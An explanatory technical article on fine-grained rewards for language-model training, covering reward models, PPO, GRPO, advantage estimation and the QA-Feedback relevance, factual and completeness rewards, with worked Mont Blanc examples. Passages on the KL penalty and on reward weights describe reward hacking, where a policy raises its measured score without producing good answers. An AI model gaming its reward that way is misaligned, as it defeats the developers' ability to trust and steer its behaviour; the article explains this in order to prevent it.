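# Fine-grained rewards for language models: separate scores by segment and by error type

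## Background: training a language model on scores of its answers

Fine-grained rewards are training signals that score the parts of a language model's answer separately, or score different kinds of error separately. They are a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. RLHF usually gives each answer a single score. A fine-grained method might score every sentence, or give one score for factual accuracy and another for relevance, or do both.

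RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the training that follows a model's first pass over web text into three kinds: imitation of example answers, RLHF and related methods for preferences that are hard to write down, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Training on long explanatory answers mostly uses RLHF, since no simple program can check whether an explanation is relevant or complete.

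A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. It then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process until it draws a special end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy, the rule for choosing actions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that all the randomness in this process comes from the policy, because adding a given token to a given text has only one possible result. They put typical vocabularies at 32,000 to 150,000 tokens. Training changes the probabilities the model assigns to these tokens at each step.

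### Learning a reward from comparisons

To shift the probabilities in a useful direction, the trainer needs a measure of quality. People struggle to write down what makes an answer good, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) described what became the standard procedure for using such comparisons. The researchers used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers contractors had written. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

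These pairs train a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. It is itself a language model, with an output layer that produces one number instead of a probability for each token. The usual recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, links the numbers to the comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, there is an even chance that a judge prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two points, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

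Training on a single learned score can greatly improve a model's answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But any ambiguity in the rankings carries over to the score, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When they evaluated finished models, they also marked particular faults, such as made-up facts and failure to follow the instruction. The reward model learned only from the rankings, not from these more detailed judgments.

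The last step trains the policy. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself, this would go wrong sooner or later, because the reward model is only an approximation of human judgment. A policy that moves far enough from ordinary text may find answers that score well and read badly. That is a case of reward hacking: raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The standard guard against it is a penalty for drifting from the starting point, and the policy then maximises the average of

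r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π_start a frozen copy of it from before this step. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. It breaks down into one term per token. If training has doubled the probability of a token, that token costs 0.69β. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point and a small one gives it more room to chase the reward.

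### Spreading one score over many tokens

Suppose a user asks how high Mont Blanc is and who climbed it first, and the policy answers: "Mont Blanc is about 4,800 metres high. Edward Whymper climbed it first, and Chamonix has excellent restaurants." The first sentence is true. The claim about Whymper is false, since Jacques Balmat and Michel-Gabriel Paccard made the first ascent in 1786. The clause about restaurants may well be true, but it is irrelevant to the question.

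Suppose the reward model gives this answer 0.4 (the figures in this example are invented). An answer that stated the height but named no climber might also get 0.4. A reader can't tell the two answers apart from the score alone, or see which words should be kept. Yet the training algorithm has to adjust the probability of every token in the answer. Deciding which tokens were responsible for a reward is called the credit assignment problem. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, argues that this is difficult in RLHF because the reward normally arrives only when the answer is finished. A single score for the whole answer, given at its last token, is called a holistic reward.

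The algorithm subtracts the expected score for the prompt from the answer's score of 0.4, and the difference is called the advantage. If answers to this prompt usually get 0.6, the advantage is −0.2, and training makes the answer's tokens less likely. A positive advantage makes them more likely. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the change. The two main algorithms differ in how they get the expected score.

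Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains a second network alongside the policy. This value model, or critic, predicts the reward still to come from any given point in the answer. Suppose it predicts 0.6 before the first word, 0.7 after the true sentence and 0.45 after the name Whymper. The simplest estimate of the advantage subtracts the prediction before each token from the final score of 0.4. That gives −0.2 to the first word and −0.3 to the name, so the true sentence is penalized nearly as much as the false claim. PPO usually uses a refined estimate that gives more weight to the change in the prediction from one token to the next. That change is +0.1 over the true sentence, −0.25 at the name and −0.05 over the restaurants. PPO also limits each update by no longer pushing a token's probability in the same direction once it has moved by a set fraction.

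A good value model can thus recover much of what the single score leaves out about where an answer goes right or wrong, but it has to learn this from the same final scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematical problems, gives this as one reason for dropping the value model. The other reason is the extra memory and computation it requires, as a value model is typically about as large as the policy. The paper's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), instead has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation. The paper's experiments used 64 answers per question.

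If four answers to the Mont Blanc question score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, their average score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.16. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the answer about Whymper, which scored 0.4, gets an advantage of roughly −1.3. Every token in that answer gets this advantage, including those that state the height correctly. GRPO moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training objective so that it does not affect this calculation.

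Over many samples the unfairness tends to average out, because the correct height turns up in good answers as well as bad ones, while Whymper's name turns up mostly in bad ones. But the signal is noisy and takes many answers to become clear, and it gets noisier as answers get longer. Even so, Yang and colleagues describe methods without a value model, especially GRPO and its variants, as the current default for language models. Sampling extra answers takes few resources compared with keeping another large network in memory. Much current training therefore assigns one advantage to the whole answer, which is the coarsest possible credit assignment.

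### Scoring more often and scoring by kind

The score of 0.4 doesn't indicate where the faults are or what kind they are. Scoring more often shows where they are. The density of the scores is how often they are given: once per answer, once per sentence, or once for each part of a sentence. A stretch of text that gets its own score is called a segment. Scoring each type of fault separately, such as irrelevance or factual error, shows what kind they are, and the score for each type is called a category reward. Either method can be used without the other, as the Mont Blanc answer shows.

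| | One overall judgment | A judgment for each kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Once per answer | Mediocre | Some of it is false; some of it is irrelevant |
| Once per segment | First sentence good, second sentence bad | First sentence sound; the Whymper claim is false; the Chamonix clause is irrelevant |

Work on mathematical reasoning has mostly made scores denser without separating them by error type. Lambert explains that a process reward model scores each step of a solution only for correctness. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO built on such scores, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. Zhang instead divides the single score of a finished answer among its tokens or phrases, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. This avoids using a reward model to score half-finished answers,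 which were absent from its training data and which it may score wrongly. In the Mont Blanc case, either approach could assign the low score to the second sentence, but neither would show whether the policy should correct the name or drop the restaurants.

The form with three categories comes from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). They trained one reward model for irrelevance (together with repetition and incoherence), one for factual error and one for missing information, using faults that annotators had marked in answers to factual questions. They then used PPO to train a policy on a weighted sum of the three rewards. The density differs by category, with a score for each part of a sentence for irrelevance, each sentence for factual error and the whole answer for missing information. Scoring the whole answer is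 hard to avoid for missing information, because there are no words to attach the fault to. For example, if the Mont Blanc question had also asked for the year of the first ascent, the answer would be missing the year, but no particular part of it would be wrong for that reason.

Because such a system changes density and category together, an improvement over a holistic reward could come from either. Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only density. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, to continue web text without becoming toxic, using rewards from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. One version of the training scored the finished text, and the other scored each sentence by how much it lowered or raised the toxicity of the text up to that point. The sentence scores add up to the score of the finished text, apart from a constant, so the two versions reward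 the same thing at different times.

The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and averaged the toxicity score of the worst one across prompts. This average fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the holistic reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, and the sentence rewards also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps. The same detector gave the rewards and measured the outcome, so the result shows that the model learned the detector's standard faster, but not how human readers would have judged the texts. It is still good evidence that the timing of rewards matters by itself. Toxicity was the only category, so the experiment doesn't show what scoring separate categories adds.

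Both remedies have drawbacks. Yang and colleagues warn that each component added to a reward gives the policy one more thing to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer opportunities. Category rewards also require someone to decide how much a false claim should count relative to an irrelevant one, which denser rewards alone do not. The usual solution is to multiply each category reward by a fixed number, its reward weight, before adding them up.

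The weights raise the question of whether a developer can steer or remove one category of behaviour without changing the others. Removal can mean training again without that category's reward, or taking the behaviour out of a trained model, and success at one does not imply success at the other. Wu and colleagues found that their reward models competed during training, with relevance falling as completeness rose. This might mean that both behaviours depend on the same features inside the model. It might also follow from the task alone, since a longer answer has room for more of the needed facts and for more digressions.

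## From marked errors to three reward models

The conflict between these rewards may also have begun earlier, in how people marked errors. Wu and colleagues took their questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with long answers written by people. One question is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. A good answer names both Robert Borden, who held the office until July of that year, and Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. In ASQA, a system has to search Wikipedia for evidence, but Wu and colleagues supplied relevant passages with each question so that the model and the annotators worked from the same fixed text. Their version, QA-Feedback, has 3,853 training questions, 500 development questions for comparing and selecting models, and 948 test questions.

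The researchers first fine-tuned T5-large, a fairly small language model, on the human answers to 1,000 of the training questions. This model then wrote one answer to each of the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk marked the errors in these answers. The researchers had chosen 15 of them after reviewing about 70 entries to a qualification test.

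### What the workers marked

Each worker saw the question, the passages, the model's answer and the human answer from ASQA as a reference. Wu and colleagues asked workers to highlight each faulty stretch of text, or span, as tightly as possible. Each span got one of five labels: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, or incoherent. Wu and colleagues later merged these labels into relevance errors (irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent), which a reader can detect without the passages, and factual errors (inconsistent or unverifiable), which a reader needs the passages to detect.

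Both categories are narrower than their names suggest. Text was relevant if it answered the question or gave background that the reference answer also gave, so a detail could be irrelevant only because the reference's writer had left it out. When asked where the flat iron cut of meat comes from, the fine-tuned policy correctly named the shoulder, then copied several sentences about the steak's flavour and price. Those sentences count as an error, though another writer might have kept some of them. Workers judged facts against the passages, so a true statement that no passage mentioned was an error unless it was common sense.

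Workers marked passage sentences containing information that the model's answer left out. This was either an answer to the question or background that also appeared in the reference. About 75% of the model's answers lacked some of this information. Of the marked sentences, 31% contained a missing answer and the rest contained missing background. Finally, workers corrected the model's answer with as few edits as possible, and the researchers later used the corrected versions to train the completeness reward.

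### Why each category has its own density

Wu and colleagues measured agreement by having two workers mark the same 300 answers. The workers often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended. In the Mont Blanc answer, for example, one worker might highlight "excellent restaurants" and another the whole clause about Chamonix.

Other studies have also found low agreement between annotators. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared two people's marks on the same summaries using F1, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.28–0.34, and fell to 0.11–0.20 when the marks also had to name the same type of error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap of at most 0.51 between human annotators marking translation errors.

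Workers agreed much more often on whether a larger unit contained an error. They agreed on 83% of sub-sentences (the parts of a sentence between commas or semicolons) for relevance, 92% of sentences for factual error and 85% of answers for completeness. Wu and colleagues used these units to set how often each reward is given, so the frequency reflects what people could label consistently.

Some of this agreement would arise by chance. If two workers each called 75% of answers incomplete at random, they would still agree on about 63% of all answers. Scoring larger units also makes the rewards less precise. The second sentence of the Mont Blanc answer has two sub-sentences, so the relevance reward can penalize the restaurants without penalizing the mention of Whymper. The factual reward has only one score for the whole sentence, so it penalizes the harmless words along with the false name.

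### How marks became rewards

All three reward models start from Longformer-base, a language model built to process long texts, not generate them. It takes in the whole answer at once, so a segment's score can depend on the text after it.

The relevance model reads the question and the answer, but not the passages. A separator token precedes each sub-sentence, and at each separator the model predicts whether the next sub-sentence contains a relevance error. To make the training labels, the researchers first discarded relevance spans shorter than five words, which they thought carried little information or came from overly strict workers. They then labeled a sub-sentence "has error" if any remaining relevance span overlapped it, even by one word. The model is trained with a standard classification loss. During policy training, a sub-sentence earns +1 if the model predicts no error and −1 if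 it predicts one, regardless of how confident the model is.

The factual model works the same way on whole sentences, again with an output of +1 or −1, and its input includes the passages. The main difference is that Wu and colleagues excluded sentences with a relevance error but no factual error from its training data.

For completeness, the researchers turned the corrected answers into comparisons. They matched each sub-sentence of a corrected answer to the passage sentence that shared the most wording with it. The matched passage sentences form a set S, which represents what a complete answer should cover. They then sampled four answers to the same question from the fine-tuned policy and matched each in the same way, which gave a set S′ for each answer. Its completeness is

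score(y) = |S′ ∩ S| / |S|

that is, the share of the required passage sentences that the answer y covers. If a corrected answer draws on five passage sentences, an answer that covers four of them scores 0.8 and beats one that covers three. Four answers make six pairs, and after dropping ties the researchers had 6,821 pairs. The completeness model reads the question, the passages and the answer, and gives the answer a single score r. It learns from the pairs in the same way as an ordinary preference model, with the loss

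−log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

The completeness formula rewards only coverage. An answer that copied every passage in full would score 1, however much of it was irrelevant. Because the matching depends on shared wording, a sentence with the wrong name in it could also count as covering the passage sentence it misreports. Adding another passage sentence can never lower the completeness score but can easily lower the relevance reward, so the two rewards are in some tension by definition.

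### Accuracy and typical mistakes

Wu and colleagues tested the reward models on answers to the development questions. The last row of the table gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common label, calculated from the share of each label in the training data. For pairs, guessing is right half the time.

| | Relevance | Factual error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | Sub-sentence | Sentence | Whole answer |
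| Training data | 7,379 with an error, 8,059 without | 1,600 with an error, 3,411 without | 6,821 pairs |
| Reward | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | Any number |
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 77.8% | 70.9% of pairs |
| Accuracy of guessing | 52% | 68% | 50% |

The factual model has the highest accuracy but the smallest lead over guessing, about 10 points compared with 17 for the relevance model. That lead understates its usefulness, because always guessing "no error" would catch no errors. Its F1 score for finding sentences with errors is 67.5 out of 100, close to the relevance model's 68.5. Judged against the workers' labels, though, about three in ten relevance rewards and more than two in ten factual rewards have the wrong sign.

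The researchers also trained a holistic reward model on 14,981 pairs of answers that the same workers had compared for overall quality. It predicted the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues take the gap between this and the 70.9% for completeness as evidence that overall quality is more ambiguous than one specific fault. That is plausible, and their workers did agree more on each kind of fault than on overall preferences. But the two figures measure different things, because the preference model predicted people's choices while the completeness model predicted the result of a formula, which is consistent by design.

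The researchers also inspected 20 mistakes by the relevance model, and all 20 concerned background information. In some cases the model rejected background that the workers had accepted, and in others it was the reverse. The model rarely rejected a direct answer to the question. This pattern matches the weak point in the definition, which counts background as relevant only if the reference happens to include it.

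In 20 mistakes by the factual model, the sentence often paraphrased a passage loosely instead of copying it. If the model tends to reject correct paraphrases, its reward will push the policy towards copying, but the researchers did not report how many of the mistakes were correct sentences rejected and how many were errors missed. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in direct answers, where the policy had made something up or picked the wrong name from a passage. The factual model caught over 80% of these errors.

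### Text already marked irrelevant

The error categories overlap more than the use of three separate models implies. If a span had several faults, workers were told to use the first label that applied, in the order irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent, unverifiable, incoherent. Workers therefore did not check irrelevant or repetitive text for factual errors. Suppose the Mont Blanc answer had ended with "and Chamonix is in Italy". Chamonix is in France, but a worker would have marked the clause as irrelevant. If the question had asked where Chamonix is, the worker would have marked the same clause as a factual error.

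The rule saves workers from verifying text that should not be there, and it avoids penalizing the policy twice for one clause. But it also makes the factual category depend on the relevance category. The factual labels cover only errors in text that is neither irrelevant nor repetitive, so they don't measure how often irrelevant or repetitive text is false.

This rule affects the balance of error types in the data. Of all the error spans, 76% were relevance errors and 24% were factual errors. If, hypothetically, one in ten of the relevance spans also contained a false or unverifiable claim, a separate factual check would have found about 32 factual errors for every 100 spans instead of 24. The rule probably doesn't fully explain the imbalance, because the fine-tuned policy also copied heavily from the passages. Copied text is usually faithful to its source, but much of it may be irrelevant.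 The rule may also help explain why so many factual errors were in direct answers, since background text was the most likely to be marked irrelevant and so the least likely to get a factual check.

The rule also affects what the factual model learns. Wu and colleagues left out sentences with only a relevance error, which made sense because nobody knew whether those sentences were true. As a result, every sentence with irrelevant material in the factual training data also had a factual error and was labeled "has error". The model could learn from this to treat irrelevance as a sign of falsehood. It then has to score every sentence the policy writes, including irrelevant but true ones, for which it never had a label. The reported accuracy does not show whether the model learned this association. If it did, the factual reward would also discourage irrelevant text, and the two scores could move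 together in training for reasons unrelated to the policy's internal features.

### Cost, and models in place of workers

Marking the errors in one answer in detail took a worker about 6 minutes and cost about $1.65 per question, or roughly $5,500 for all 3,353 questions. Collecting ordinary preferences, where a worker compared four answers with one another, took the same time and cost the same amount. Writing a reference answer takes about 15 minutes.

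Wu and colleagues wondered in 2023 whether a language model could give this feedback. By 2025 it was clear that models could, and far more cheaply. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with crowdworkers at marking errors in short reports generated from data, such as weather forecasts. The error types were similar to those in QA-Feedback and included contradiction, unverifiable claims, incoherence and repetition. Marking 1,000 reports cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

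Neither the models nor the crowdworkers marked errors very reliably. The researchers judged a sample of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them, and found 49.5% fully correct. In a separate sample of the crowdworkers' marks, 45.3% were correct. The models' sample included a harder task, detecting propaganda techniques, so the comparison may understate the models' accuracy. Models often found a real problem but gave it the wrong label, such as calling a contradiction incoherent. In a system with category rewards, this matters more than a misplaced boundary, because the penalty goes to the wrong reward. Kasner and colleagues also note that marking spans is a poor way to record omissions.

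Newer models have narrowed the gap unevenly. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people about mistranslations as well as people agreed with each other. The models still did worse than people on most other measures, and they had particular trouble with rare types of error. A developer who wants a separate reward for a rare error type may therefore have few labels for it, and those labels may be the least accurate.

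Another approach scores the whole answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, instead of using spans. A developer writes a rubric for each prompt, and a model judges whether the answer meets each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores, the same way that Wu and colleagues combined their categories. Because each criterion applies to the whole answer, the scores distinguish kinds of fault but don't show where they occur.

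Rubric judging is cheap; in *Autorubric* (2026), judging for 50 training steps cost about $12. Style and format improved most in that run, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that even a judge with 1.7 billion parameters can work well. This judge was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, so the model doesn't have to write a verdict. Training with the probe raised a policy's score on a set of science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with a judge of 8 billion parameters that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594, and that judge took more than ten times as long.

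Developers increasingly use automatic claim checkers to find factual errors. The widely used VeriScore has a language model extract the checkable claims from an answer and compare each with web search results. The original version took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for scoring thousands of answers during training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They used the faster version as part of a reward that also covers detail and relevance.

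*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on VeriScore's reliability. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported a claim 78% of the time. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time, though these were presumably the easier claims. VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. As a reward, it would seldom favour an unsupported claim, but about a third of its penalties would fall on supported claims.

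The verdict also depends on the source used to check the claim. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points in most cases. A claim with no support in the chosen source gets the same label as a false one, just as QA-Feedback merged unverifiable and inconsistent statements.

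QA-Feedback's workers never checked the facts in irrelevant text, but VeriScore checks every claim and gives full credit for true ones that have nothing to do with the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do in general. VeriScore accepted those claims as supported. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out such material, and its relevance labels matched the two annotators' shared judgment on 86% of claims. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Useful background was hard to distinguish from digression, as it was in QA-Feedback.

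Completeness is the hardest category to automate because the judge has to know what a good answer would have contained. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, cites earlier work in which a model agreed with human annotators 89% of the time about whether answers to medical questions were missing content. But it describes it as an open question whether a model can match a skilled clinician when there is no fixed list of what to include. Wu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by supplying the passages and a reference answer, but most questions people ask a chatbot come with neither.

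## How a segment's reward reaches the tokens

Once a judge of some kind has scored an answer, the scores still have to reach the tokens. PPO needs one reward per token, whereas the scores for relevance, factual error and completeness belong to stretches of text of different lengths. Wu and colleagues combine them with this formula:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1[t = T(k, j)] · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_start(a_t | s_t) )

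Here r_t is the reward for token t. The sums run over the categories k and the segments j within each category. R_k(x, y, j) is the score that category k's reward model gives to segment j of the answer y to prompt x, and w_k is the category's reward weight. T(k, j) is the position of the segment's last token. The term 1[t = T(k, j)] equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so the whole score goes to the segment's last token. The final term is the token's KL penalty, where a_t is the token and s_t is the text before it.

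The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual error and 0.3 for completeness. For the Mont Blanc answer, suppose that the relevance and factual models judge it correctly and that the completeness model gives it −1. The KL penalty is zero at the start of training, because the policy and its frozen copy are still identical. The only tokens with a reward are then the ones at the ends of these three sub-sentences:

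| Sub-sentence | Relevance | Factual error | Completeness | Reward on last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mont Blanc is about 4,800 metres high. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| Edward Whymper climbed it first, | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| and Chamonix has excellent restaurants. | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The word "Whymper" gets a reward of zero. The factual model scores whole sentences, so the penalty for the false name goes to the full stop after "restaurants". The comma that closes the Whymper clause gets +0.3 for relevance. If PPO trained each token only on its own reward, it would discourage the full stop but not the false name.

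### From rewards to advantages

PPO avoids this by turning the rewards into advantages. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_(t+1) + λ² · δ_(t+2) + … , where δ_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) is the value model's prediction, just before token t, of all the reward still to come. The quantity δ_t is the reward the token earns plus the change in that prediction. It measures how much the token changes the expected total reward, so we can call it the token's "revision". A token's advantage is its own revision plus all later ones, each multiplied by λ once for every token it is away from the current one. The full formula also has a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, which means no discounting, and the calculations below also use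 γ = 1.

The Mont Blanc answer has 20 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. In this example, λ is 0.95 and the value model predicts a total of 1.0 before the first word. The table shows seven of the tokens, with invented predictions.

| Token | Reward | Prediction before | Prediction after | Revision δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mont | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 4,800 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.68 |
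| Full stop after "high" | +0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.79 |
| Whymper | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.09 |
| Comma after "first" | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Chamonix | 0 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.4 | −0.40 |
| Final full stop | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest penalty now falls on "Whymper", although that word's reward was zero. The value model lowered its prediction by 0.8 when the wrong name appeared. By the end of the answer, it already predicted the reward of −1.1, so the final full stop receives no penalty.

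In code, the calculation starts at the last token and works backwards. verl, an open-source training library, computes each token's advantage by multiplying the next token's advantage by λ and adding the current token's revision. It takes a single list of rewards with one number per token.

### Credit for later segments

The first sentence was true and relevant and did slightly better than expected, but its tokens are still penalized. The advantage of −0.68 for "4,800" is the sum of +0.17 from the end of its own sentence, −0.62 from "Whymper" and −0.23 from "Chamonix". A segment determines where a reward enters the calculation, but the reward affects every earlier token in the answer. It doesn't affect later tokens, which is why the words after "Chamonix" get an advantage of zero.

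Some of this backward flow is useful. If a policy opens by copying the middle of an encyclopedia article, further irrelevant copying becomes more likely, so the opening should share the penalty. The rest is noise. If the value model were exact, the revisions after any given token would average zero over all possible continuations, so the penalty on "4,800" would average out over many samples.

λ determines how much of this noise gets in. With λ at 0, each token would get only its own revision, and "4,800" would get nothing. That would work well with an exact value model, but any error in the predictions would directly affect the update. With λ at 1, the predictions between a token and the end of the answer cancel out, leaving the reward earned from that token on, minus the prediction before it. "Mont" would then get −1.0. This estimate relies much less on the value model, but every chance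 event later in the answer affects it.

### Rewards at the end of a long answer

The standard policy in the question-answering experiment wrote answers of about 99 tokens on average, so the last token came 98 steps after the first. With λ at 0.95 and no discounting, a reward on the last token reaches the first token directly with a weight of 0.95^98, or about 0.007. With λ at 0.99, the weight is 0.37. Any other influence of that reward on the first token has to come through the value model, which must predict early in the answer whether the score will be high or low.

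This affects the categories unequally. A relevance score at the end of a ten-token sub-sentence reaches the sub-sentence's first token with a weight of 0.63. The completeness score always arrives at the end of the response, so its effect on the opening sentences depends almost entirely on the value model. Wu and colleagues tried λ at 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and in both experiments chose 0.95 for fine-grained rewards and 0.99 for holistic ones. The higher value makes sense for holistic rewards, which are given only at the end and must reach tokens further back. But the completeness reward must reach back just as far, and the fine-grained system still uses 0.95 for it.

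The value model in that experiment was T5-base, a smaller model from the same family as the policy, because the researchers were short of GPU memory. Its training target summed the later rewards without multiplying them by λ, so the model learned to predict values in which distant rewards were not reduced.

Training the value model with a λ of 0.95 can fail badly on long answers. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve competition mathematics with long written reasoning and a single check of the final answer. Under ordinary PPO, its solutions became much shorter and its scores fell. The researchers found two causes. The end reward faded before it reached the value model's predictions for early tokens. The value model had also started as a copy of a reward model, which gives low scores to unfinished text, so its predictions tended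 to rise as a solution went on, and early tokens got undeserved credit. The researchers then trained the value model in advance on solutions from a fixed policy, and used a λ of 1 for the value model while keeping 0.95 for the policy. With these changes, the score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

*VAPO* (2025), a later method from the same company, ByteDance, also adapts the policy's λ to the answer's length. It sets λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the length in tokens and α is a constant. A reward at the end of the answer then reaches the first token with a weight of about e^(−1/α), regardless of length. The older setting is still common. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training library, uses 0.95 in its example, though the library also supports a separate λ for the value model.

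The problem was milder in the question-answering experiment than in mathematics, where answers are often many times longer than 99 tokens. Still, these results suggest that a fine-grained system with a poor value model would handle completeness worse than the other two categories.

### The detoxification experiment

If distance from the reward is a problem, splitting the same total reward into parts given throughout the text should help. Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment with GPT-2 tests this with a single category. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence-level prompts from the web that tend to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. The policy was GPT-2 large, and the value model was the smaller GPT-2 base. Each continuation could have at most 48 tokens, or perhaps two or three sentences.

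Write P_0 for the toxicity score before the policy has written anything, P_1 for the score after its first sentence, and so on up to P_n for the finished text. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means more toxic. The holistic version pays 1 − P_n on the last token. The sentence version pays sentence j the change P_(j−1) − P_j, which is positive if the sentence lowered the toxicity. Added up over the text, these changes cancel in pairs:

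(P_0 − P_1) + (P_1 − P_2) + … + (P_(n−1) − P_n) = P_0 − P_n

The two totals differ only by 1 − P_0, which nothing the policy writes can alter.

For example, suppose the score goes from 0.05 to 0.10, then to 0.60 after an insult, then to 0.55 after a polite closing sentence. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.50 and +0.05, which add up to −0.50. The holistic reward is 0.45. With sentence rewards, the −0.50 arrives at the end of the insulting sentence. With a holistic reward, the value model has to learn to lower its prediction by that amount at the same place. If it did this perfectly, the two versions would give every token the same advantage at equal λ. Sentence rewards can therefore help only by reducing what an imperfect value model has to learn.

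The table shows a large benefit on the test prompts. Results for the two reinforcement learning versions are averaged over three training runs. Toxicity is again the average score of the worst of four continuations. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency, is lower when a larger model, GPT-2 XL, assigns the text a higher probability. Dist-3 measures diversity, based on the share of three-token sequences that are distinct. GeDi and DExperts are earlier methods that steer the choice of tokens as the model writes.

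| | Toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity (dist-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.931 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 | 0.938 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 | 0.922 |
| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.926 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.932 |

Sentence rewards lowered toxicity further and kept perplexity and diversity close to those of the original GPT-2. They required one request to the toxicity detector per sentence instead of one per text.

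The two versions used different settings, however. The researchers searched the same range of values for both and chose settings that gave similar perplexity during tuning. The holistic version used a KL weight β of 0.3 and a λ of 0.99, while the sentence version used 0.1 and 0.95. In their search, a larger β lowered perplexity and raised toxicity, so the weaker KL penalty may explain part of the sentence version's lead on toxicity. It can't explain the better perplexity, because a weaker penalty should have made that worse. The λ values, if anything, make the result more striking, because the holistic version already had the setting that suits a distant reward. Over 48 tokens, an end reward reaches the first token with a weight of 0.62 at a λ of 0.99, but only 0.09 at 0.95. The experiment is a fair comparison of two tuned systems, but running both with the same β and λ would show how much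 of the gap comes from timing alone.

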